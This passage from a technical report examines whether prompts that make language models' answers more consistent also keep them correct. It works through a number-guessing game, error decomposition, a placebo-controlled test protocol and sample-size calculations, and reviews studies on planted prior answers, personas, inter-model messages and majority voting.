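expected switching = (change in p)² + the sum of p(1 − p) for the two rounds

If the probability of choosing A falls from 0.8 to 0.5 between two independent choices, the probability of switching is 0.09 + (0.16 + 0.25) = 0.50. The 0.09 is the squared change in probability, and 0.16 and 0.25 are the variances of the two choices. A prompt can therefore reduce switching by keeping the probabilities from drifting or by making each choice less random.

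To test stability under irrelevant context, the tester adds text unrelated to the secret, such as a paragraph about the weather, and checks whether the belief or guess changes. Extra text can also affect the other kinds of stability. When Kingston and colleagues added a transcript of earlier hands to the prompt, Mistral's play became more sensitive to the labels on its actions. Its score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means that relabelling makes no difference, while the other two models' scores barely changed.

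### Same evidence, same belief

The posterior depends only on the prior and the evidence. Suppose the evidence is a "yes" to "is it above 4?" and a "no" to "is it above 6?". The tester can reword the request, swap the order of the two answers or add the paragraph about the weather without changing the posterior. If the second answer becomes "yes", the posterior changes a lot. The probabilities of 7 and 8 each rise from 1/14 to 4/11, and the total variation distance between the old and new posteriors is 0.58.

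A test of a stabilising prompt should vary both the wording and the evidence. Suppose that without the prompt, the model's stated belief moves by 0.10 on average between equivalent wordings and by 0.50 when the second answer changes. With the prompt, these figures fall to 0.02 and 0.20. The model has become much less sensitive to wording, but its belief now moves only about a third as far as the evidence requires, and a test that varied only the wording would miss this problem.

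Showing that a model's play stays the same is easier than showing that it adapts. Kingston and colleagues also measured whether the models' play improved against an opponent over many hands, and all 30 results were inconclusive.

### Five players with different agreement

A tester can calculate how agreement relates to success in a short version of the noisy game. The player always asks "is it above 4?" and then "is it above 6?", and then guesses. The computer answers truthfully with probability 0.8, so there are four possible pairs of answers:

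| Answers | Probability of these answers | Most probable numbers | Posterior probability of each | Chance that two draws from the posterior match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.22 | 7, 8 | 0.364 | 0.283 |
| yes, no | 0.28 | 5, 6 | 0.286 | 0.194 |
| no, no | 0.37 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| no, yes | 0.13 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0.154 | 0.145 |

The probability of hearing "yes, no" is 0.28. The numbers 5 and 6 fit both answers and contribute 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.08 each. The other six numbers fit only one answer and contribute 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 8 = 0.02 each.

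A player that always says 5 is right only when the secret is 5, which is 12.5% of the time. A player that names the most probable number is right with the probability in the fourth column. Its overall accuracy is the average of those figures, weighted by how often each pair of answers occurs, which is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.26. If this player always breaks ties the same way, such as by naming the lowest number, it also agrees with itself every time.

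Another player might draw its guess at random from the posterior. After "yes, no", two of its runs make the same guess with probability 2 × (2/7)² + 6 × (1/14)² = 0.194, and the weighted average over all four pairs of answers is 0.207. The player is also right with probability 0.207, because the secret, given the answers, has the same distribution as a guess from another run.

| Player | Agrees with itself | Is right | Guess is a best response to the posterior |
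|---|---|---|---|
| always says 5 | 100% | 12.5% | 28% |
| names any number at random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 41% |
| names the most probable number, fixed tie-break | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| names the most probable number, random tie-break | 36% | 26% | 100% |
| draws from the posterior | 20.7% | 20.7% | 76% |

Perfect agreement occurs with both the lowest and the highest success rate in the table. If a prompt makes the last player always say 5, agreement rises from 20.7% to 100% and success falls to 12.5%. If the prompt makes that player name the most probable number with a fixed tie-break, agreement also rises to 100%, but success rises to 26%. A tester who measures only agreement cannot tell these two prompts apart. Low agreement can also be harmless, as with the player that breaks ties at random.

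With real models, agreement between answers often indicates that they are correct, but not reliably. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. Answers that recurred across runs were more likely to be correct, but 13.4% of the wrong answers were highly stable, and nearly all of those were the same in all 20 runs. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 answered medical questions the most consistently across five prompt styles but was the least accurate model. It chose the same wrong option under all five styles for 77 of 200 questions.

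The relation between consistency and correctness may also depend on how hard the task is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that consistent behaviour went with correct answers on easy questions for most models, but with wrong answers on hard ones. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, the scoring program marked 52 wrong, although about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form. A tester who tries a stabilising prompt only on easy games could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

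### Steadier reports with a larger error

The same problem affects stated beliefs. Suppose the model has heard only the first "yes", so the correct probability that the number is above 4 is 0.80. The tester asks for this probability many times and calculates the average squared error of the replies. It has two parts:

average squared error = (average report − correct probability)² + variance of the reports

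The first part is the squared *bias*, the error that remains after averaging all the replies. The second is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how much the replies scatter around their own average.

| | Average report | Standard deviation | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0104 |
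| With the prompt | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.0004 | 0.0229 |

The prompt cuts the standard deviation to a fifth but more than doubles the error. With this standard deviation, the prompt would reduce the error only if the average report stayed within 0.10 of the correct value.

The tester should also compare the prompt with the simpler remedy of asking several times and averaging the replies. If the replies are independent, averaging ten of them without the prompt divides the variance by ten and gives an error of 0.0014. Averaging ten replies with the prompt barely helps, because the error of 0.0225 from the bias remains. But averaging ten replies takes ten times as many calls, so a prompt that reduces variance without adding bias would still be useful.

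### The protocol

The tester should run the same games with and without the prompt and change nothing else:

1. Before running anything, write down the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable.
2. Generate the games with several random seeds, making each number the secret equally often. Save every secret and the random draws that determine which answers are false.
3. Play every game with no added prompt, with the stabilising prompt, and with a neutral prompt of the same length.
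4. Repeat each game several times at more than one temperature.
5. Ask for the belief and the guess in separate copies of the conversation.
6. Report agreement, belief error, belief-action consistency and success as separate scores, each with its chance level.

The test includes the neutral prompt because any extra text can change a model's outputs. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a prompt to beat both an untreated baseline and a placebo with the same form but no useful content. In that study, small models retried programs they had got wrong. They passed the public tests in 10 of 40 hard cases when given information about the errors, and in 12 when given the placebo. The difference is too small to show that the placebo was better, but the result provides no evidence that the information about the errors helped.

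A neutral prompt is difficult to write. To test data-science instructions, Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, wrote unrelated instructions about office supplies, matching the token length of the real ones to within 1%. Huang warns that unrelated instructions can still change behaviour. The pass rate was 66.9% with the office-supplies instructions and 68.3% with no added text, a difference that could be due to chance, so both comparisons are worth keeping. The control prompt in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a clear, properly formatted choice. It would be a poor control here because asking for a clear choice might itself make answers steadier, though it was reasonable for a study of false correlations.

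A stabilising prompt needs to be tested at several temperatures because its effect may depend on how much the outputs vary without it. At temperature 0, the outputs may already be too consistent for the prompt to improve them. In the card games of Kingston and colleagues, much of the constant play disappeared at a temperature of only 0.2. They also note that at temperature 0 their random seeds changed only the cards, so the spread between seeds was a poor measure of uncertainty in the model's behaviour.

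Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs either. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times with settings that should have removed all randomness, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that tiny numerical differences can change one token and then grow over a long conversation. For some models, including GPT-5 according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), the tester cannot set the temperature and can only repeat the runs at the fixed setting.

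Miller argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that lowering the temperature to get cleaner data can change the score itself. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, it gets 2/3 of them right on average. At temperature 0, it gets a question right whenever that probability is above 1/2, which is true of 3/4 of the questions. The score rises by about eight percentage points, although the model itself has not changed.

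### How many games to play

A tester who finds no significant difference in success has not shown that the prompt is harmless. Suppose the model wins 26 of 100 games without the prompt and 22 of another 100 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of almost 14 points. To rule out a loss, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the true loss is probably smaller. When testing whether longer reasoning harms accuracy, Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, similarly registered a threshold of six percentage points before collecting data. Setting a margin in advance is unusual. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated one.

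Suppose the margin is 5 points, and the model names the most probable number and is right 26% of the time. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of approving a prompt that really costs 5 points, and an 80% chance of approving one that costs nothing. If the two conditions use different games, each needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 952 games

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. Ruling out a loss requires passing only one test. Singh uses the same formula to show that two models differ by less than a margin in either direction, which requires passing two. With this many games, the chance of passing both would be only about 60%.

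A 5-point margin may be too generous. The model beats random guessing by only 13.5 points, so a 5-point loss would remove more than a third of its advantage. But a stricter margin requires many more games, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. Ruling out a 2-point loss takes nearly 6,000 games per condition.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. If both conditions play the same games, with the same secrets and the same false answers, bad luck in a game affects both conditions. In the formula, the tester then replaces 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.385 with the share of games that exactly one condition wins. If that share is 10%, 248 games are enough, each played once in each condition. The tester has to record which results belong to the same game. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but no link between them, which ruled out paired tests.

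*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) extends the idea to the models' own randomness. Two models generate tokens using the same random draws, which can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. A tester who controls how the system samples tokens could try this with two prompts.

Pairing can also increase the number of games needed. Suppose the prompt changes only how the model breaks ties, so that it names the highest of the most probable numbers instead of the lowest. The model still wins 26% of games under each condition, but never the same games, so in 52% of games it wins under exactly one condition. The paired test would need almost 1,300 games to rule out a drop in the win rate, even though the prompt causes none.

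The tester can solve this problem by scoring each guess by the posterior probability of the number the model named, instead of as 1 or 0. After "yes, no", a guess of 5 or 6 earns 2/7 of a point. The long-run average is the same, but the score no longer depends on which number was the secret. In this game, every score would lie between 0.014 and 0.364, so about 150 unpaired games per condition are enough even in the worst case. This works only if the reference posterior is correct, so the tester should still record the actual wins as a check.

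Ten runs of each of 95 games give less information than 950 different games, because all the runs of one game share its luck. Huang ran each task three times and counted the majority result as one outcome. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for related questions, and found that it was three times as large as the usual one on one reading test.

The test should report how large the loss could be, not just whether there is a difference. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in Korean and English, detected a difference between the languages for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, so all were within the 10-point margin the study treated as acceptable. An average can also hide many changes in individual answers. Singh describes two compressed versions of a model whose accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, although one was right and the other wrong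 on 17.7% of questions. The tester should therefore report how many games changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

### When outputs should vary

In some tasks, always making the same choice is a bad strategy. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the model wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If it always chooses heads, an opponent who notices will choose tails and win every round. If it chooses heads 70% of the time, the same opponent still wins 0.4 points per round on average. Only a model that chooses each side with probability 1/2, independently each round, gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Two runs of such a model make the same choice in half the rounds on average, and a prompt that raises this rate of agreement makes the model easier to beat.

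The tester won't see this harm if the opponent also plays at random, because every strategy then breaks even. Kingston and colleagues scored randomisation by comparing each action's payoff with the best available against an equilibrium opponent. In matching pennies, this kind of score would not penalise a player that always chose heads, because heads and tails earn the same against that opponent. The tester needs an opponent that looks for patterns in the order of the moves as well as their frequency, since a model that alternates between heads and tails chooses each half the time but is completely predictable.

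Exploration requires changing choices between turns. Suppose button A pays a point half the time, and button B pays a point either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. A player with ten presses who sticks to its first choice earns 5 points on average, whichever button it picks. A player who tries B first, then uses the other nine presses on B after a win or on A after a loss, earns 6.44 on average. This second player always responds to the same results in the same way, so its choices can agree perfectly between runs, but an instruction not to change its mind could lower its average score by 1.44 points. Lorè and colleagues also note that some switching is a reasonable response to what another player has done.

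Variation between runs is useful when several copies of a model work on one problem. After "yes, no" in the number game, two copies that both guess 5 have a 2/7 chance that at least one is right. If one guesses 5 and the other 6, the chance is 4/7. If each picks 5 or 6 at random, the chance is 3/7, so variation helps even when the copies don't coordinate.

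## What stabilising prompts have done to correctness

Researchers can directly test how a stabilising prompt affects beliefs by adding one to a game with a known posterior and measuring the change in belief error. The studies below, on instructions, earlier answers, personas and messages, provide only indirect evidence about beliefs. Some used tasks with a right answer, but none compared a stated belief with an exact posterior.

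### Fixed instructions and formats

People who want repeatable outputs often write strict rules and a fixed output format into the prompt. Riasat used such prompts in the gene study, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to select genes from a table produced by a standard statistical analysis. In one prompt, Riasat told the models to list every gene with a false discovery rate of at most 0.05, to use only the table, and to return only a data object with two named fields. The table had a column for this rate, so the models only had to read it and apply the cut-off.

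Riasat ran each request ten times and measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Two lists of 20 genes that share five have an index of 5/35, or 0.14.

| What the index compares | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| model and reference, rates up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| model and reference, rates from 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
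| model and reference, top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| repeated runs, top 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| two wordings of a ranking request | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Each of the three models repeated its own list of the top 20 borderline genes exactly on every run, but only Gemini's list was correct. About five of the 20 genes on GPT-5.2's list were correct. Claude was the steadiest of the three, since its answers also stayed the same between the two wordings, but they never matched the reference. In a separate check, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

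Zero is an odd score for a leading model on a task that amounts to reading one column. Claude may not have received the table in a readable form, in which case the score is weak evidence of its ability to select genes. But whatever the cause, the repeated runs did not reveal the problem. The study also can't show how much the strict format contributed to the stability, because it compared thresholds, rankings and wordings, but not prompts with and without the format.

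A model can also give the same answer across wordings for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of 200 medical questions. Each question was asked in its original wording, in formal language, in plain language, with an instruction to answer as a physician, and with almost no framing. The temperature was 0, and replies were limited to ten tokens, which left the models no room to reason. Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 questions.

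Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, answered 200 questions from MedQA, a set based on the United States medical licensing exam. It gave the same answer under all five styles on 127 questions, and that answer was right on 50 of them (39%) and wrong on 77. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%). For this model and these questions, consistency did not predict correctness.

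Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have inherited habits from the larger model that trained it, such as a preference for answers in certain positions. Rewording a question would not affect such a habit, because the options stay in the same order. A tester can check for it by shuffling the options, as Samanta and colleagues did in their film recommender. All five models received the same prompts, so Hariprasad's study doesn't show that any prompt made Gemma 2 steadier.

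### Earlier answers left in the conversation

Another way to make a model steadier is to let it see its earlier answers. In the forecasts of Filbry and colleagues, models broke the rules of probability much less often when they answered in a shared conversation. But earlier answers can be wrong, so being consistent with them doesn't guarantee correctness.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the conversation. In one version of their test, the conversation showed the model giving the same wrong answer to the same question several times, with no correction from the user. The model then had to answer the question again. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options, so it was often an answer the model would rarely have chosen itself.

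They sampled 50 answers to each of 50 graduate-level science questions and measured the spread as entropy, which can be at most 2 bits with four options. The last column of the table is the share of wrong answers that repeated the planted one. A model unaffected by the planted answer would still give it in about a third of its mistakes, because there are three wrong options.

| Model | Entropy, nothing planted | After 2 planted answers | After 5 | After 10 | Mistakes that repeat the planted answer, after 10 |
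|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.892 | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.864 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.582 | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.159 | 0.997 | 0.680 | 0.479 | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.783 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 94% |

The fall in entropy is a rise in run-to-run agreement. Nam and colleagues describe it as a rise in confidence, but they did not ask the models for probabilities.

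Accuracy fell as agreement rose. In three of the small open models, it dropped by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five, averaged over six sets of questions. Larger models also lost accuracy. On 43 problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37% on average when the wrong answer appeared as their own and 39% when the user suggested it. Among the small models, how reliably a model solved a problem on its own was only weakly related to how well it did after seeing a wrong answer.

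Some of this influence is reasonable. Someone who has forgotten the details of a calculation may sensibly trust the result they wrote down, and a user's suggestion can be evidence if users are usually right. But the effect also grew with repetition, which is harder to defend. Five copies of an answer are no stronger evidence than one unless they come from separate attempts, and the conversations showed no new work.

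Correct answers also reduced variety. Without an example, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts at one coding problem. After seeing a correct solution five times in the conversation, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. The model therefore seems to settle on the answer it has seen, whether or not that answer is correct.

In the number game, this would also stop a model from using later evidence. If a player guesses after hearing the answer to "is it above 4?" and repeats that guess after hearing the answer to "is it above 6?", it is right 20% of the time, compared with 26% for a player that uses both answers. The first guess was a best response when the player made it, so the whole loss comes from keeping it. A tester can measure the influence of an earlier guess by adding a false record of one to one copy of the conversation. The record contains no evidence about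 the secret number, so the reference posterior stays the same, and any change in the stated belief is an error.

Nam and colleagues also found that training can reduce the damage from planted mistakes. After three of them, Gemma 2 2B answered 55% of a set of school science questions correctly. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers raised this to 71%, and adding planted mistakes to the training prompts raised it to 88%. But the trained models did not necessarily get better at correcting their own errors over several attempts.

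### Personas

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a cautious accountant. Developers may hope that a persona will give a model a stable character, which in the number game would mean similar beliefs and guesses in similar positions.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas make models' self-reports match their behaviour more closely. Each of 11 models answered a questionnaire about how it would act in a specific task, then did the task. The tasks covered risk-taking in a card game, giving in to other people's opinions, reporting confidence honestly, and implicit bias. The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's reports and its behaviour over several dozen runs.

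When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the correlation between the models' self-reports and their behaviour was 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for giving in to others. In separate conversations, the correlations fell to 0.53 and −0.07. The drop to −0.07 suggests that the earlier agreement came from having the questionnaire in the same conversation, since the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar but their behaviour changed.

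The researchers then added 30 personas, and self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But the correlation between reports and behaviour in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for giving in to others. No model that had lost this correlation regained it, and the correlation weakened in Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models that had kept it without personas.

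The gain in consistency may be smaller than it looks. The runs with personas all used a temperature of 0.2, while those without mixed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the lower temperature alone could make reports steadier. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured consistency as a correlation between conversations, which rises when reports differ more from one persona to the next. If the random variation in a report has a variance of 1 and the variance between conditions is also 1, the correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If personas raise the variance between conditions to 3, the correlation becomes 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, although each report is as noisy as before. These doubts don't affect the main finding that steadier reports did not restore the link with behaviour.

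None of these tasks had a reference posterior, and answers to a questionnaire about intentions don't state beliefs about a hidden state. The closest lesson for the number game is that steadier beliefs don't show that a model's actions have become more consistent with its beliefs. Kingston and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a memory of earlier hands. The memory made play less constant in some games but did not make the models' actions consistent with their beliefs.

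Personas can also make models worse at following instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same requirements, such as a set number of sentences or an exact closing phrase, and a program checked whether the replies met them. In all eight models, the share of replies that met every requirement was lower with the role, by amounts ranging from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B.

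The same study gives weak evidence that personas made the models steadier. Scores for keeping to earlier commitments across a conversation rose in seven of the eight models, by at most 7.6 points on a 100-point scale. But another language model assigned these scores, and when judges from other companies rescored 200 pairs, whether the effect was positive or negative depended on the judge. There is stronger evidence that personas gave the answers more expert depth, because that gain remained with the other judges and after adjusting for length. A persona can therefore improve an essay but still be a bad choice for a test where the answer must contain only eight decimals.

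Ji and colleagues compared prompts with and without a role but did not test a neutral phrase of the same length, so some of the loss may come from adding any text at all. They also found that compliance fell most for requirements about a reply's content and less for those about its layout.

Role-play had mixed effects on accuracy in the clinical study. Phi-3 Mini answered 48% of the MedQA questions correctly when given only the question and 26.5% when prompted to answer as a physician. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, Llama 3.2 did best with the role-play prompt, at 65%. This result is an exception to Hariprasad's conclusion that role-play consistently lowers accuracy.

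### Messages between players

The most favourable evidence comes from games in which models could send each other messages. In the study by Lorè and colleagues, pairs of small models repeatedly chose A or B, and in one condition they sent each other a short non-binding message before every round. Players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and background story, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady.

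This study also recorded payoffs. In the table, "A" is the share of choices that were A, and the payoff is the average per player per round.

| Game | Fall in switching (points) | A without messages | A with messages | Payoff without | Payoff with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 45.8 | 58.6% | 82.1% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 51.6 | 61.6% | 84.4% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 38.7 | 70.6% | 89.1% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
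| Harmony | 43.5 | 70.5% | 89.9% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

Harmony is the clearest case because it has a right answer. Choosing A earns a player 5 points if the other player also chooses A and 3 if the other chooses B, while choosing B earns only 1 or 0. A is the best response whatever the player believes about the other. The models chose A 19 percentage points more often with messages, so their play became steadier and better.

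In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether messages made the models' choices more correct depends on how correctness is measured. Each player gets 3 points if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If one chooses B and the other A, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0, so B scores higher in any single round. If the partner chose A 82% of the time whatever the player did, always choosing B would score about 4.3 points per round, and always choosing A about 2.5. By that standard, messages moved the models away from the best response. However, the partner may retaliate in later rounds, and the players did not know when the game would end, so cooperating can be sensible. The two players' combined score was clearly higher with messages.

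Most of the gain came from Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which tended to alternate between A and B. In Harmony, Qwen's payoff rose from 2.37 to 4.68. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B chose A at least 85% of the time without messages, and their payoffs in Harmony barely changed.

In Harmony, two players who alternate in step average 2.5 points per round. They get 5 if both settle on A and 0 if both settle on B, but steadiness is scored as perfect in both cases. The messages helped because the models settled on A.

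To test whether a message's content mattered, the researchers replayed the models' decisions with different text in its place. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the sky is blue, lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences lowered it by 4.8 points and the real message by 4.4, so comparing the real message only with no message would have overstated the effect of its content. When the same unrelated sentences appeared as a message from the partner, they made all four models less steady. The replays changed only the latest message and kept the history fixed, so they don't capture effects that build up over a game.

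An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), used the same four models but only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages significantly increased stability in 17 of 24 combinations of model and story. The study measured stability by how closely all players' average cooperation rate followed a smooth curve over ten rounds. This average can hide switching by individual players. If half the players alternate A, B, A, B and the other half B, A, B, A, the average stays at 50% and looks perfectly stable.

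Lorè and Heydari put stability before payoff. They argue that people can correct a system that settles into a consistent but poor policy more easily than one that swings unpredictably. This is reasonable when someone can recognise the poor policy. In the number game, a tester who sees that a model always reports 0.65 when the correct probability is 0.80 can correct for the error. But a doctor who gets the same wrong diagnosis from a model five times has no known answer to check it against, and may find the repetition reassuring.

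They also ran the games at temperature 0, where all 100 repetitions of a condition were identical. Without messages, Qwen and Granite were still very unstable within each run, swinging between cooperation and defection in nearly every story. Messages removed most or all of these swings. But Falcon, which had been perfectly stable without messages, became highly unstable with them when the story was about social life.

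### Beliefs that drift less

*From Drift to Coherence*, mentioned earlier in connection with the martingale property, bears more directly on belief. It reports that models' beliefs drifted less, with no loss of accuracy. This is a better result than steadiness alone, because a model that became steady by fixing on wrong answers would normally lose accuracy.

A model's belief error can grow while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose that after a "yes" to "is it above 4?" and a "no" to "is it above 6?", a model gives 5 and 6 a probability of 0.15 each and every other number about 0.117. It will still guess 5 or 6, so it will be right as often as a perfect reasoner. But the total variation distance between its belief and the posterior is 0.27, because it has hardly responded to the evidence. A model that makes all its updates smaller will tend to drift less and can keep the same top answer.

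### Majority voting

A tester can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer, without changing the prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this method for step-by-step reasoning in 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled many lines of reasoning for each problem and counted only the final answers. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a well-known set of school mathematics problems, probably because correct lines of reasoning end in the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

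Voting helps on a question if the right answer is the model's most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time. If a wrong answer is more common, voting hurts. Both effects grow with the number of samples. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote over 101 samples picks the right one about 99% of the time. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, with the right answer still at 40%, the same vote is right only about 14% of the time.

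The number game gives a similar pair of cases. After the same two answers, a player that draws its guess from the posterior says 5 or 6 more often than any other number. Another player has a bias towards 7 and says 7 with probability 0.4, and 5 and 6 with probability 0.3 each:

| Player | Single guess is right | Winner of a large vote | Voted guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| draws from the posterior | 0.19 | 5 or 6 | 0.29 |
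| biased towards 7 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.07 |

The two players do about equally well with single guesses. Over repeated large votes, the first player's answers would split about evenly between 5 and 6, which are both best responses, while the second player would always answer 7, which is a mistake. A tester who looked only at agreement would therefore choose the worse player. No vote can do better than 0.29 here, because the two answers don't contain enough information to separate 5 from 6.

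Hariprasad's results give a later test of voting, with different wordings in place of sampled reasoning. The study counts a model's overall answer to a question as the one it gave most often under the five prompt styles. Comparing the accuracy of this vote with the average accuracy of the five styles shows how much voting helped:

| Model | MedQA: average style, vote | MedMCQA: average style, vote | PubMedQA: average style, vote |
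|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 41.2%, 48.0% | 47.9%, 53.0% | 45.4%, 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 45.7%, 49.0% | 51.9%, 55.5% | 59.3%, 65.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 37.0%, 40.0% | 40.8%, 43.5% | 34.9%, 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9%, 45.0% | 43.1%, 45.5% | 40.9%, 42.5% |

The vote did better than the average style in 11 of the 12 cases, by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from replies with no valid answer, which count as wrong but rarely win a vote. Phi-3 Mini, which gained the most, gave no valid answer in 10.5% of its MedQA replies.

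The exception is Gemma 2 on PubMedQA, where the vote did slightly worse than the five prompt styles did on average. The plain-language prompt scored 47.5% there, while three of the others scored about 30% or less, so the weaker prompts could outvote it. Using the plain-language prompt alone would have been much better than voting, but a tester needs an answer key to identify it as the best. With only 200 questions, some of its lead over the other four may also be due to chance.

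Voting works best when the samples make different mistakes, but samples that all follow the same planted answer tend to make the same one. In Nam and colleagues' test, for every question, Gemma 2 9B gave the same reply in all 50 samples after ten planted answers, so a vote would have been no more accurate than a single reply. Starting each sample in a new conversation avoids this problem but doesn't remove a bias in the model itself, such as the preference for 7.

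### When agreement suggests a correct answer

The success of voting shows that agreement can be evidence of correctness. In the 11 cases where the vote beat the average style, when one style disagreed with the majority, the majority was right more often. The study of diffusion language models described earlier found the same tendency across repeated runs, but it also found a minority of wrong answers that hardly ever changed.

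The usefulness of agreement as a signal depends on its source. If separate lines of reasoning reach the same result, their agreement is some evidence for it, because they could have gone wrong in different ways. Repeated answers add almost no evidence if the model is copying an earlier answer or favouring an option's position. This may explain why consistency did not predict Gemma 2's accuracy on MedQA, and why the study of agents that disagree with themselves found that consistent behaviour on hard questions often went with wrong answers.

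Agreement also has to vary to be informative. In Riasat's top-20 task, all three models had a run-to-run agreement of 1.00, so it could not identify the one with the right list.

A stabilising prompt can therefore do harm without changing a single score for accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 50 of them it always gives the same answer, which is right 45 times. On the other 50 its answers vary, and the most common one is right 20 times. A user who accepts the steady answers and checks the rest will accept five mistakes. Now suppose a prompt makes the model repeat its most common answer every time:

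| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a steady answer | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers among the steady ones | 45 | 65 |
| Mistakes a user accepts by trusting steady answers | 5 | 35 |

The most common answer is right on 65 questions in both conditions, but the user no longer knows which answers to check. The fall in entropy that Nam and colleagues measured suggests this could happen, since the models' answers hardly varied after wrong answers as well as right ones. A tester can check for this by reporting how many answers are steady in each condition and how often those answers are right. In the number game, the model's stated probabilities could show the user which answers to check, provided that the prompt hasn't distorted them too.
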